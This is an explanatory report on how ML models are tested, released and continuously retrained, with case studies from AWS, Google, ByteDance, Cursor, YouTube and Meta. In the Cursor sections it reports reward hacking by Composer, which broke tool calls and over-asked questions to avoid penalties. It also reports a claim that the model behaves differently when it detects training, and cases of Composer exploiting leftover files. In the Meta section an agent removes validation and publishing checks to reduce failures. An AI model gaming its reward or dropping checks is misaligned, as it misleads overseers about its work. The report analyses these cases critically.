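Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.011, n is about 163,000. Larger harms need far fewer cases:

| New version's error rate (current version: 1.0%) | Cases needed in each arm | Time at 1,000 cases an hour in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2,300 | A little over 2 hours |
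| 1.5% | 7,700 | About 8 hours |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | Almost 7 days |

A two-hour canary release could catch a version that doubles the error rate, but it would probably miss an increase from 1.0% to 1.1%. That increase would add 10,000 errors over ten million payments.

The current version usually handles most of the traffic during a canary release, which reduces the number of cases the new version needs. If the new version gets 10% of cases, it needs about 94,000 instead of 163,000. But a fraud team with 10,000 payments a week would send only 1,000 a week to the new version, so the test would take 94 weeks, and a weekly pipeline would produce 93 more versions in that time.

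A shadow deployment can measure small differences with much less data, because both versions score the same payments and tend to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose the current version alone is wrong on 0.1% of payments, and the new version alone is wrong on another 0.2%. The error rates still differ by 0.1 percentage points, but about 24,000 labelled payments are enough to detect the difference. Refused payments still lack labels, so shadow deployment works best when the model's decision doesn't affect the outcome, as in weather forecasting.

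Because chargebacks arrive late, a one-day canary release will provide almost no information about missed fraud, even with millions of payments. Its alarms must use quicker signals, such as the share of payments refused or the number of customers who complain.

A canary test can also reject good versions, as the live trial did in Sadeghian and colleagues' experiments. At 5% significance, weekly tests on equally good versions would falsely find a difference two or three times a year. Software that checks the results every hour and stops at the first significant difference will produce many more false findings.

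### Full release and automatic rollback

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes in *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* how its machine-learning platform, SageMaker, replaces a model. In canary mode, SageMaker starts a second group of machines with the new version and sends them a small share of the traffic. It then monitors alarms for a set time, which AWS calls the baking period. If no alarm goes off, SageMaker moves the rest of the traffic. A team can instead move traffic in several equal steps, or all at once.

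The old machines keep running during this process, so a rollback only has to send traffic back to them. AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* describes a final baking period after the new version has taken over all the traffic. If that also passes without an alarm, SageMaker shuts down the old machines. A team that discovers a problem a week later has to redeploy an earlier version. Google Cloud's design keeps a pointer to the previous model for this purpose.

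Automatic rollback in SageMaker works only if the customer has set up alarms, according to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*. AWS gives two example alarms, one for failed requests and one for slow responses. A fraud model that approved every payment would respond quickly and without errors, so neither alarm would go off. Customers can add their own measurements, such as the share of payments refused, but they have to decide what to measure and what level is unacceptable.

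An alarm's configuration also affects what it can catch. The example for failed requests averages errors across the old and new machines. If the new version handles 10% of traffic and fails on 5% of its requests, while the old version never fails, the combined error rate is 0.5%, so an alarm set at 1% would not go off. The example for slow responses measures only the new machines and looks at two five-minute periods, so a much shorter baking period could end before the alarm went off. Both examples treat missing measurements as healthy, which avoids false alarms when there is little traffic but could hide a failure in the monitoring.

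These safeguards aren't available for models that run on certain older specialised chips or in software from AWS's marketplace. AWS moves all the traffic to those models at once, with no final baking period.

Even a fast rollback doesn't undo decisions the new version has already made. If a bad version declines 3,000 legitimate payments in 20 minutes, restoring the old one won't complete those purchases or recover money from fraudulent payments the bad version approved.

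### How many models Google released

The best evidence here on how often trained models reach users is a 2021 study of Google pipelines, now several years old. Xin and colleagues found that about 80% of the roughly 450,000 models in their sample never went into service. They also found an average of about three unreleased models between releases, which matches the one-in-four figure given earlier. Their sample included only pipelines that had released at least one model, so the unreleased models did not come from abandoned projects.

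Automated tests probably didn't reject all of the four in five models that weren't released. About half of the pipelines didn't have the standard checks. Many pipelines also trained several models in parallel on the same data to compare them, so some of the unreleased models were probably losing candidates or experiments.

Xin and colleagues tested four other explanations:

| Possible reason for not releasing a model | What they found |
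|---|---|
| A limit on how often the pipeline could release | They considered this very unlikely, because training took 168 hours on average and releases were about 40 hours apart |
| The type of model | Release rates varied widely between types, but every type had a rate below 60% |
| A change in the data | Similarity to the previous model's data averaged 0.109 for released models and 0.099 for unreleased ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
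| A change in the training code | The code was the same as for the previous model in 84% of released cases and 85% of unreleased ones |

The last two results are fairly convincing evidence that changes in the data and code were not major causes. The argument against a release limit as a cause is weaker. If training takes a week but releases are less than two days apart, several training runs must overlap. Models could then finish training more often than the pipeline was allowed to release them.

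Xin and colleagues estimated that unreleased models accounted for more than 30% of all computing, even after leaving out work that other models might have reused. They therefore trained a separate model to predict, before each training run began, whether the resulting model would be released. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In a test on past runs, it could have avoided half of the wasted computing without preventing any releases.

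This would automate one more decision, because software would reject some versions before they were trained. Mistakes would be hard to find, because if the predictor wrongly skipped a training run, there would be no model to test. A team could let a small random share of the rejected runs go ahead to check whether the predictor was still accurate.

### Where platforms put the human decision

Commercial platforms let customers add a person to this process, but differ in where that person acts and how easily software can take over that person's role.

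| Platform | Where a person can decide | What happens by default | How to automate or avoid the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | The approval status in the model registry | A version in a model group can't be deployed until its status is "Approved" | Code can set the status, including when it registers the version |
| Databricks | An approval task in a deployment job | Nothing, until a team creates a job and connects it to a model | Leave out the task, disconnect the job or set the approval tag with code |
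| Microsoft Azure Machine Learning | An approval gate in the deployment pipeline | The gate is optional | Start the deployment automatically when a new model is ready |
| Google Cloud | The choice of which version has the "default" label | The first version gets the label automatically | Code can give the label to a new version when it uploads it |

SageMaker comes closest to requiring approval. A model version's status can be "PendingManualApproval", "Approved" or "Rejected", and AWS's *CreateModelPackage* states that a versioned model must be approved before deployment. Versions that a pipeline registers start as pending unless the team specifies otherwise, according to Barking Iguana's blog post *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*.

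No person has to be involved, despite the word "manual" in the first status. A pipeline can register a version as approved from the start. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* also explains how to write code that approves a version if its test score is high enough. In AWS's project templates, approval then starts the deployment. An organisation can restrict who may approve versions, and AWS's *Update a model package stage and status example (boto3)* shows a role with permission to mark models as approved at the development stage.

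In the same templates, changing a version from approved to rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved. This is a convenient way to roll back, but it can restore another bad model. If versions 10, 11 and 12 were all trained on the same faulty data, rejecting version 12 deploys version 11, and the team has to reject all three to get back to version 9.

Databricks uses a separate deployment job. This feature is in public preview, and Databricks describes its approval mechanism as experimental. The simplest example job in Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* evaluates each new model version, waits for approval and then deploys it. The first run always fails at the approval task. A reviewer then looks at the test results and clicks "Approve", which tags the version and restarts the job from the approval task.

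Databricks' template code for this task, *approval*, checks only whether the tag reads "approved". A script with the right permissions could add the tag and restart the job without anyone looking at the results. To prevent this, an organisation can allow only particular people to add the tag. It can also stop owners from approving their own models, or require separate approvals from the legal and security teams.

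The evidence a reviewer sees depends on when the approval task runs. In Databricks' example of a staged release, the new version goes to 1% of traffic, then 10%, and then either to everyone or back to the old version. A person approves it before the first stage, so they see only the results on stored data. The job then checks the live results. A team that wanted a person to judge those could add a second approval task after the 10% stage.

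Microsoft describes two optional approvals by a person, one after a model is registered and one before it goes into production. In Microsoft's *MLOps model management with Azure Machine Learning*, creating a trained model can automatically start a deployment, and the team controls the rollout by changing the percentage of traffic each version receives.

Microsoft's designs typically don't retrain image and text models automatically when performance falls, because a person first has to label new examples of the kind the model gets wrong. This labelling is the person's main contribution, and it may be more useful than approving a finished model based on its score.

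Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* describes movable labels for model versions. One version must always have the "default" label, and commands that don't specify a version use that one. Moving the label changes the default version, but doesn't require anyone to examine test results. If someone deletes the default version, the label automatically moves to the next most recent version, which may not be the one the team would have chosen.

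On all four platforms, a team can have a person examine every version or let a script release them all. An "Approved" status in SageMaker looks the same in either case. To find out whether anyone reviewed a particular version, an auditor would need a record of who changed the status and what evidence they had at the time.

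## What changes when a model learns continuously from its users?

A recommendation system chooses which videos to show people, and they watch or skip them. Their reactions become training examples, and the updated model then chooses videos for the same people. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Fraud detection has a weak feedback loop, since a payment the model refuses never produces a chargeback. In a recommendation system, nearly all the data depend on the model's choices, and a video it never shows produces no data. A reviewer of this data sees how people reacted to the previous model's picks, which may differ from what those people would have chosen for themselves.

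### Recommendations that change within minutes

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to update recommendation models every minute or so. It is a form of online learning and works as follows:

1. The service logs the features behind each recommendation and, separately, what the user did.
2. A program matches the two records and turns them into a training example. Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so the program keeps unmatched features on disk.
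3. Training machines use the examples to update their own copy of the model.
4. Every minute or so, they send the numbers that have changed to the machines that serve users.

The last step is feasible because only a small part of the model changes each minute. The models are several terabytes, but most of that is a separate list of numbers for each user and item. If 100,000 of those lists change in a minute and each is 4 kilobytes, the system has to send about 400 megabytes. The rest of the model changes slowly, so ByteDance sends it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

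Liu and colleagues describe no test that an update must pass before it reaches users. They save a daily snapshot of the model in case a machine fails. A team could presumably use the snapshot to undo a bad update, but the model would lose up to a day of learning.

To measure the value of frequent updates, they used a public dataset containing a week of advertisements and clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then divided the last two into slices and tested the model on each slice before training on it. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, which is 50% for guessing.

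| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gained about a quarter of a point. Updating every hour added another 0.12 points, and updating every 30 minutes added only 0.02 more. Small gains can be valuable to a large advertising business, but this experiment gives little reason to update every minute instead of every hour.

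ByteDance also ran a week-long live test on one of its advertising models and reported daily "AUC improvement" of 14% to 18%. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated this, or how old the comparison model was. If these were ordinary percentage increases from 79.4%, the AUC would be between 90% and 94%, which seems implausibly high.

The first experiment measured the benefit of fresh data and is easier to interpret, but it leaves out the feedback loop. It used clicks that had already happened, so the model's predictions couldn't affect which ads people saw or the clicks it later learned from.

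### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to confirm the prediction.

Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, each model θ has its own distribution D(θ), which describes the data that appear while that model is in service. Retraining follows this rule:

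next model = the model with the lowest average error on D(current model)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

Suppose 70% of cooking fans watch a cooking video if the service gives it no special prominence. The service shows a video more prominently when the model predicts that more people will watch it. For every ten points the prediction is above 50%, this added prominence raises the share of fans who watch by two points. The first model learned from data collected without this effect, so it predicts 70%.

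| Version | Prediction | Share who then watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Much later | 75% | 75% |

Each retraining cuts the distance from 75% to a fifth of what it was, so the model soon settles.

In other cases it never does. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a jam on a bridge. If the prediction is below 50%, drivers take the bridge and cause a jam. If it is 50% or higher, they avoid the bridge and traffic flows freely. A model trained on the jams predicts 100%, so drivers stay away. The next model learns from the empty bridge and predicts 0%, so they all come back. The predictions alternate between 100% and 0% forever, and every one is wrong. (This is an example from Perdomo and colleagues, who give it without the bridge.)

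Retraining is certain to settle if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the error measure satisfies certain mathematical conditions. For this guarantee to apply in these two examples, which use squared error, a ten-point change in the prediction must change the outcome by less than ten points. In the video example, it changes the outcome by two points. In the bridge example, moving the prediction from 49% to 50% changes the outcome completely.

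In general, the condition is ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that there is no guarantee if any of the conditions fails. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the condition on γ, so the theorem can't establish whether a system like ByteDance's will settle, though it may still do so in practice.

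A model that has settled isn't necessarily the most accurate one possible. In the video example, a prediction of 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error than the stable 75% (0.183 instead of 0.188). The prediction would be too high, since only about 77% of fans would watch, but the extra prominence would make fans behave more alike and so easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this solution, and it isn't clear that it should, because viewers might prefer a more varied selection to a lower error.

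Keeping older data can make retraining more stable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from several earlier versions of the model lets retraining settle in a broader class of problems. In the bridge example, a model that started at 0% and gave equal weight to all its past data would next predict 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. The swings get smaller and the predictions approach 50%. However, old data also slow the model's response to real changes.

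### How Cursor trained its autocomplete model

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, which assigns a number, called a reward, to each action and makes actions with higher rewards more likely. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

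0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. A person sets that threshold by choosing the rewards, and training adjusts the model to match. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

This method requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version of the model being trained. After each update, the stored suggestions come from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

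Releasing a new version of Tab is therefore a step in training rather than a decision made afterwards. Users see versions that exist partly to generate training data for the next one.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

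### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process, in a post that Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, dates to March 2026. Each cycle has five steps:

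1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all of the model's internal numbers.
4. The new version takes a set of automated tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from real programming tasks.
5. If there are no significant declines, Cursor releases the new version.

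The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day. Jackson and colleagues write that "we deploy the checkpoint" if the results are good, which leaves it unclear whether a person looks at the results first. Each update adjusts the existing model, as in online learning, but produces a separate version that someone could test and reject.

Working quickly helps Cursor keep its training data on-policy. Older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Training could still pause while a person reviewed each new version, but if each review took a day, Cursor could make at most one update a day instead of four or five.

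Cursor compared versions of the model in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. It reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, confidence intervals, the length of the test or the baseline rate of dissatisfied messages. If 5% of conversations contained such a message, detecting a 3.13% relative reduction would take about 300,000 conversations in each arm, by the formula given earlier. Cursor probably has enough users for that, so the lack of detail is a bigger problem than the size of the effects.

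The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewarded. If so, they show that training increased the reward, but they provide much less evidence that the code was better, because an edit can stay in a program and still contain a bug.

According to ZenML's *Engineering and Optimizing an Agent Harness for Production AI Coding Assistants* (2026), Cursor uses a language model to judge from users' messages whether they are satisfied. If the model misreads sarcasm or very polite complaints, the measurement will be wrong in the same way for every version. Reading a sample of the messages by hand would help reveal these errors.

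### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward, or avoids a low one, without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model writes to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. This gave the model a way to avoid penalties, though it looks like ordinary data cleaning.

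Suppose Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Cursor discards examples with broken tool calls, so they have no effect on training. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely without discouraging broken calls, and broken calls become a larger share of what the model does on that type of task. This arithmetic is enough to explain the behaviour, though Cursor describes the model as breaking the calls deliberately.

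Cursor's staff fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earned −1, trying would be the better option, at −0.6. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the behaviour.

The second case was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question couldn't. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This is often right, since a good programmer told to "clean up the database" would ask what the user meant before deleting anything. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions never became worse than editing. Without a correction, the share of responses that contained edits would have fallen sharply.

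Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They don't explain the new formula or say how many versions they released before the correction.

In both cases, the automated loop kept improving the model's score, and people had to change how the score worked. Releasing a new version every five hours also gives people less time to notice a problem. The slow decline in the earlier fraud example happened over 52 weekly versions, and Cursor could release that many in less than 11 days.

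### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and notice when the model's solution doesn't work. They see each attempt at cheating as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training system.

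Unrealistic simulations can affect how a model behaves. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect whether it is in a simulated environment, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Training on real use removes that difference. Users also object quickly if a program stops working.

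But a user's objection doesn't always count, as the broken tool calls show. Users were presumably annoyed when Composer didn't do what they had asked, but the pipeline discarded those examples. The behaviour became a bug report only after someone at Cursor recognised the problem.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. At the time, Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose it writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's records. The user tests the page and keeps the code, so the reward goes up, and the flaw may not be discovered for months. The people whose records leak may never have used Cursor, in which case their complaints won't enter the training data.

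Some harmful behaviour may even please users. A programmer who plans to store passwords as plain text might react better to a model that agrees than to one that objects. Reactions like this could teach the model to agree too readily. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 became notorious for flattering users (see the section on human approval).

The users who remain are also a biased sample. If a new version annoys experienced programmers and they switch to another model, later training data will contain fewer of their complaints. The average reaction could then improve even if nobody's opinion has changed. This effect is possible, but Cursor has not reported it.

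I think the argument holds for failures that users can see quickly and that the reward measures. For other failures, Cursor would need evidence from outside the loop. Security engineers could inspect a random sample of edits that users accepted three months earlier. Cursor could also keep a small group of users on an old version for several weeks as a fixed reference.

Companies can sometimes detect cheating in simulated tasks, too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and trained Composer to rebuild it. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled a program to recover a missing interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents, so detection didn't depend on anyone outside the company receiving bad code first.

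### What Cursor has changed since

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Its training included a new way to correct individual mistakes. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so one invalid call barely affects the final reward. Cursor now inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred and observes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for what to write next. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The method targets the same kind of behaviour as the first reward hack, although Cursor doesn't connect the two.

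The company also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Its announcement doesn't mention the five-hour loop, but that isn't evidence that Cursor stopped using it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also centres on training with simulated coding problems, and the company presented real-time training as an addition to that work.

ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026) summarises a later talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. He described an "outer loop" that collects ratings and other reactions from users and runs A/B tests on new versions, and an "inner loop" of automated tests and increasingly difficult tasks. Cursor expects the largest gains in speed from the inner loop, because that loop can run many experiments at once without waiting for users. The summary suggests that user feedback still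 played a part, but it gets the release year of Composer 2.5 wrong, so its details call for some caution.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Engadget, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*) and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on model-generated examples and reinforcement-learning tasks, and its *Grok 4.7 の紹介* describes a longer run with problems that take many hours. Neither mentions learning from live users, so it is unclear whether any model still gets a new version every five hours.

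Longer tasks would make that pace hard to keep, since a five-hour cycle would end before a user could see the result of an eight-hour task. Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to work in the background for hours before showing the user a result. Feedback would be less frequent but more informative, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

Composer's developers were also exploring versions for individual organisations. Such a model could learn a company's own coding style, but it would have fewer users to learn from, and a bad habit shared across the company would look like a preference.

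Cognition, which makes the rival coding tool Windsurf, has described a loop in which people do more of the work, diagnosing problems and deciding what to build before the model is retrained. Production feedback led its staff to notice that their agent lacked efficient tools for finding definitions and references in code. They built the tools, added them to both the product and the training environment, and retrained the model.

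## Can software agents now redesign the model as well as retrain it?

A few large companies now give language-model agents much of the work that Cognition's staff did. The agents propose a change to a production model's training recipe, write the code, train the new version and compare it with the current one. This goes beyond level 2 on Google Cloud's scale, where data scientists still choose and write every change to the recipe.

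### From a fixed menu to new code

Software could already tune a model within limits that a person sets. In a hyperparameter search, an engineer lists the settings to vary and the values to try. A fraud team might allow five learning rates (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers), four network sizes and three training lengths, which makes 60 combinations. The software trains a model with each one, or uses early results to decide which to try next, and keeps the model that scores best on payments held back from training. Neural architecture search does the same for the network's structure, which it assembles from a list of permitted parts.

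With a fixed list of options, the engineer can remove any bad option before the search starts, and no option changes how the software calculates the score. But the search can't add a feature that isn't on the list, such as one for payments made just after a password change.

A language-model agent can make changes that aren't on a preset list of options. It reads the model's code and the results of earlier experiments, then writes new code. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do this at YouTube. One agent added a second path to the network that outputs numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the main signal by these numbers, so it can turn down inputs that don't help. The design resembles a published technique, the gated linear unit, but no engineer had to list it as an option.

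This freedom also allows many more kinds of mistake. An edit could change which examples the model learns from or how the software scores it, and a reviewer would have to read the code to find out.

### YouTube's fast and slow agents

The YouTube model ranks videos on the page where people watch them. YouTube wants long-term satisfaction, which takes days or weeks to measure, so it trains the model on a reward, a formula that combines quicker signals from users' behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google and presented the system at the 2026 RecSys conference, divided the search for better recipes in a similar way. An offline agent uses quick tests on stored data, and an online agent uses slower tests on live users:

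1. An engineer gives the offline agent a research idea.
2. The offline agent, which wakes every five minutes, writes possible changes, starts training runs and scores the resulting models on stored data.
3. The system records every candidate and its score in the Experiment Journal, which both agents read.
4. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates in the journal and starts live tests of the best ones.
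5. It adds the live results to the journal and stops tests of candidates that have fallen down the ranking.
6. An engineer reviews the live results.

Because the offline agent also receives the live results, it can avoid types of change that scored well on stored data but failed with users. The record of past experiments greatly improved results in a test on optimiser settings, in which each version of the agent explored 70 ideas in each of six runs. The average loss, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.84 with the full history and 1.05 with none. Telling the language model that it was an expert also seemed to help, but the uncertainty ranges with and without that instruction overlapped almost completely.

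The offline agent has three specialised roles, one each for the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's numbers during training), the network's structure and the reward. A single role with access to all the code began to make things up once its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens. Each specialist typically changes about ten lines of a model definition that is about 1,000 lines long. The agents also needed an explicit instruction to explore, because otherwise they made tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11.

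The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten when engineers do the work. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the machines that trained the candidates. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at zero, which presumably excludes supplying ideas and reviewing results. Reviewing 100 experiments a week for 15 minutes each would take an engineer 25 hours. The agents decide which candidates reach a live test, so an engineer who looks only at the final metrics never sees most of what the agents rejected.

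### A safety limit in the prompt

Wang and colleagues published the online agent's instructions, which include a safety limit that one live metric must not rise by more than 1%.

An automated gate would stop the experiment every time the metric exceeded the limit. A language model given the same limit in a prompt will probably follow it most of the time, but nothing forces it to. The agent also has to guess the effect of any candidate that no user has tried yet.

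YouTube may well enforce limits elsewhere in its testing software, though Wang and colleagues don't describe any. The engineer's review helps prevent a bad change from launching to everyone, but it happens after users in the live test have already seen the results.

### An agent that rewrites the reward

People still changed the objective at all three of Google Cloud's levels, but at YouTube an agent called the reward specialist now writes part of it. The agent first searches the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer than other videos. It then edits the formula that the ranking model learns from.

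The reward specialist compares formulas using a score separate from training loss, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people go on to watch for a long time. Choosing the formula with the lowest training loss would favour the easiest objective. For example, a model that only has to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one that has to predict both clicks and satisfaction.

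In one successful change, the agent multiplied the existing reward by a new factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In another, the system tuned four numbers in the existing reward within two weeks. Engineers had previously spent several months trying to find values that improved both of YouTube's main metrics, without success. The system had no offline score for this task, so it tested the settings on live users.

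People still choose the live metrics and rank them by importance. How much control this gives them depends on what the metrics measure, but Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics. If the most important one were hours watched, the agent could succeed by finding a reward that keeps viewers watching videos they later regret, and all the results in the journal would look good.

The reward hacks at Cursor relied on gaps in a reward formula that people had written and could correct. When software writes the formula, a reviewer should read the formula as well as check its results. This is feasible at YouTube, where a change is only about ten lines long.

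### What YouTube gained

The table shows the changes on one main part of the site, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change | Site-wide metric | Metric for that part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
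| Second path in the network | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that path | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Four of the seven changes significantly improved the site-wide metric, and six improved the local one. Two of the three without a significant site-wide gain were meant to make training cheaper, and together they made it eight times faster. Those two only needed to avoid lowering the site-wide metric, but the test of the first can't rule out a loss of 0.05%, which would cancel the gain from the new reward.

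On the site-wide metric, the agents' changes beat, on average, 64% of those that engineers had launched by the usual method in the previous six months, and on the local metric they beat 73%. The system also found two significant improvements on a different part of YouTube, so its success didn't depend on one model.

### Why the best of many trials looks too good

YouTube's reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because a company launches the changes that did best in testing, and picking the best results also selects for luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also applies to the fraud models that were all tested on the same payments.

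The confidence intervals in the table imply that chance typically moves a site-wide result by about 0.015 to 0.023 percentage points. If YouTube ran live tests on 100 changes that had no effect, two or three would show a significant gain. The largest gain among the 100 would, on average, be about 2.5 times the typical chance error, or 0.04% to 0.06%. The site-wide gains in the table are about that large.

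Useful changes look better than they are, too. Suppose the true effects of the agents' changes vary around zero by about 0.02 points, and chance adds an error of the same size. Among the changes that measure +0.06%, the average true gain is:

0.06 × 0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.03

Half the measured gain is due to luck. The best result of 1,000 trials usually owes more to luck than the best of ten, so a system that runs more experiments will overstate its winners' gains more unless it also measures them more precisely.

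Picking the best of many trials can't explain all the results. The new reward's gain on the local metric is about seven times its standard error, and luck would practically never produce a gain that large in 100 tests. The significant site-wide gains are only about 2.6 to 3.9 times their standard errors. Wang and colleagues also don't say how many of their 100 weekly experiments reached live users, so it is unclear how many candidates the launches were chosen from. The engineers' launches were also picked as winners, so the comparison favours the agents only to the extent that they chose from more trials.

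A team can remove this bias by testing each winner again on new users and reporting only the second result. Retesting takes time and traffic, but far less than repeating every experiment.

Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* that their agent at Meta also sometimes promoted a candidate after one training run, although the results varied enough to justify another. A rule that automatically repeats such runs made these early promotions much less common.

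### How Meta's Auto-RecSys learns to run experiments

Meta has a separate system for recommendation models that take days to train. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works on several ideas at once, often on different servers, and takes each one through coding, validation, training and analysis. Language-model agents decide what to do next, while ordinary programs record the state of each experiment, because a single wrong entry could ruin the experiment.

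The system keeps a playbook for each model, a text file that an agent reads at the start of a session. The playbook lists the important files, the settings that work and the approaches known to fail, many of them written as "do not" instructions. The system adds new findings after each experiment.

Li and colleagues counted operational repairs, such as correcting a hardware setting or resubmitting a failed job, over 31 runs on one model:

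| Runs | Situation | Repairs per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The playbook was new | 4.0 |
| 5 to 20 | The playbook improved while the baseline model stayed the same | 1.3 |
| 21 to 25 | The baseline model had changed | At least one in every run |
| 26 to 31 | The playbook had absorbed the new lessons | 0.5 |

The last figure reflects three repairs over six runs, all of them in a single run. There was no comparison group without a playbook, but the setback after run 20 supports the idea that the playbook caused the improvement, because a new baseline should have mattered less if the language model had simply become better at the work.

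The count excludes time spent debugging the code for each idea, and fewer repairs don't necessarily mean better experiments. Under the playbook, if a server had no graphics processor (GPU), the agent was to skip the short validation run and submit the full training job. This avoided a validation run that would have failed on that server, but it also removed a quick chance to find a mistake before using many hours of computing. Sending the validation run to another server would have kept the check.

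In another case, an experiment failed four times at the step that publishes the model, so the agent switched to a process without that step. Skipping a step prevents it from failing, so a system meant to reduce repairs may learn to remove checks. Li and colleagues count both cases as successful adaptation. They don't report how much of the fall in repairs came from skipping steps.

### Checkpoints that a researcher can switch off

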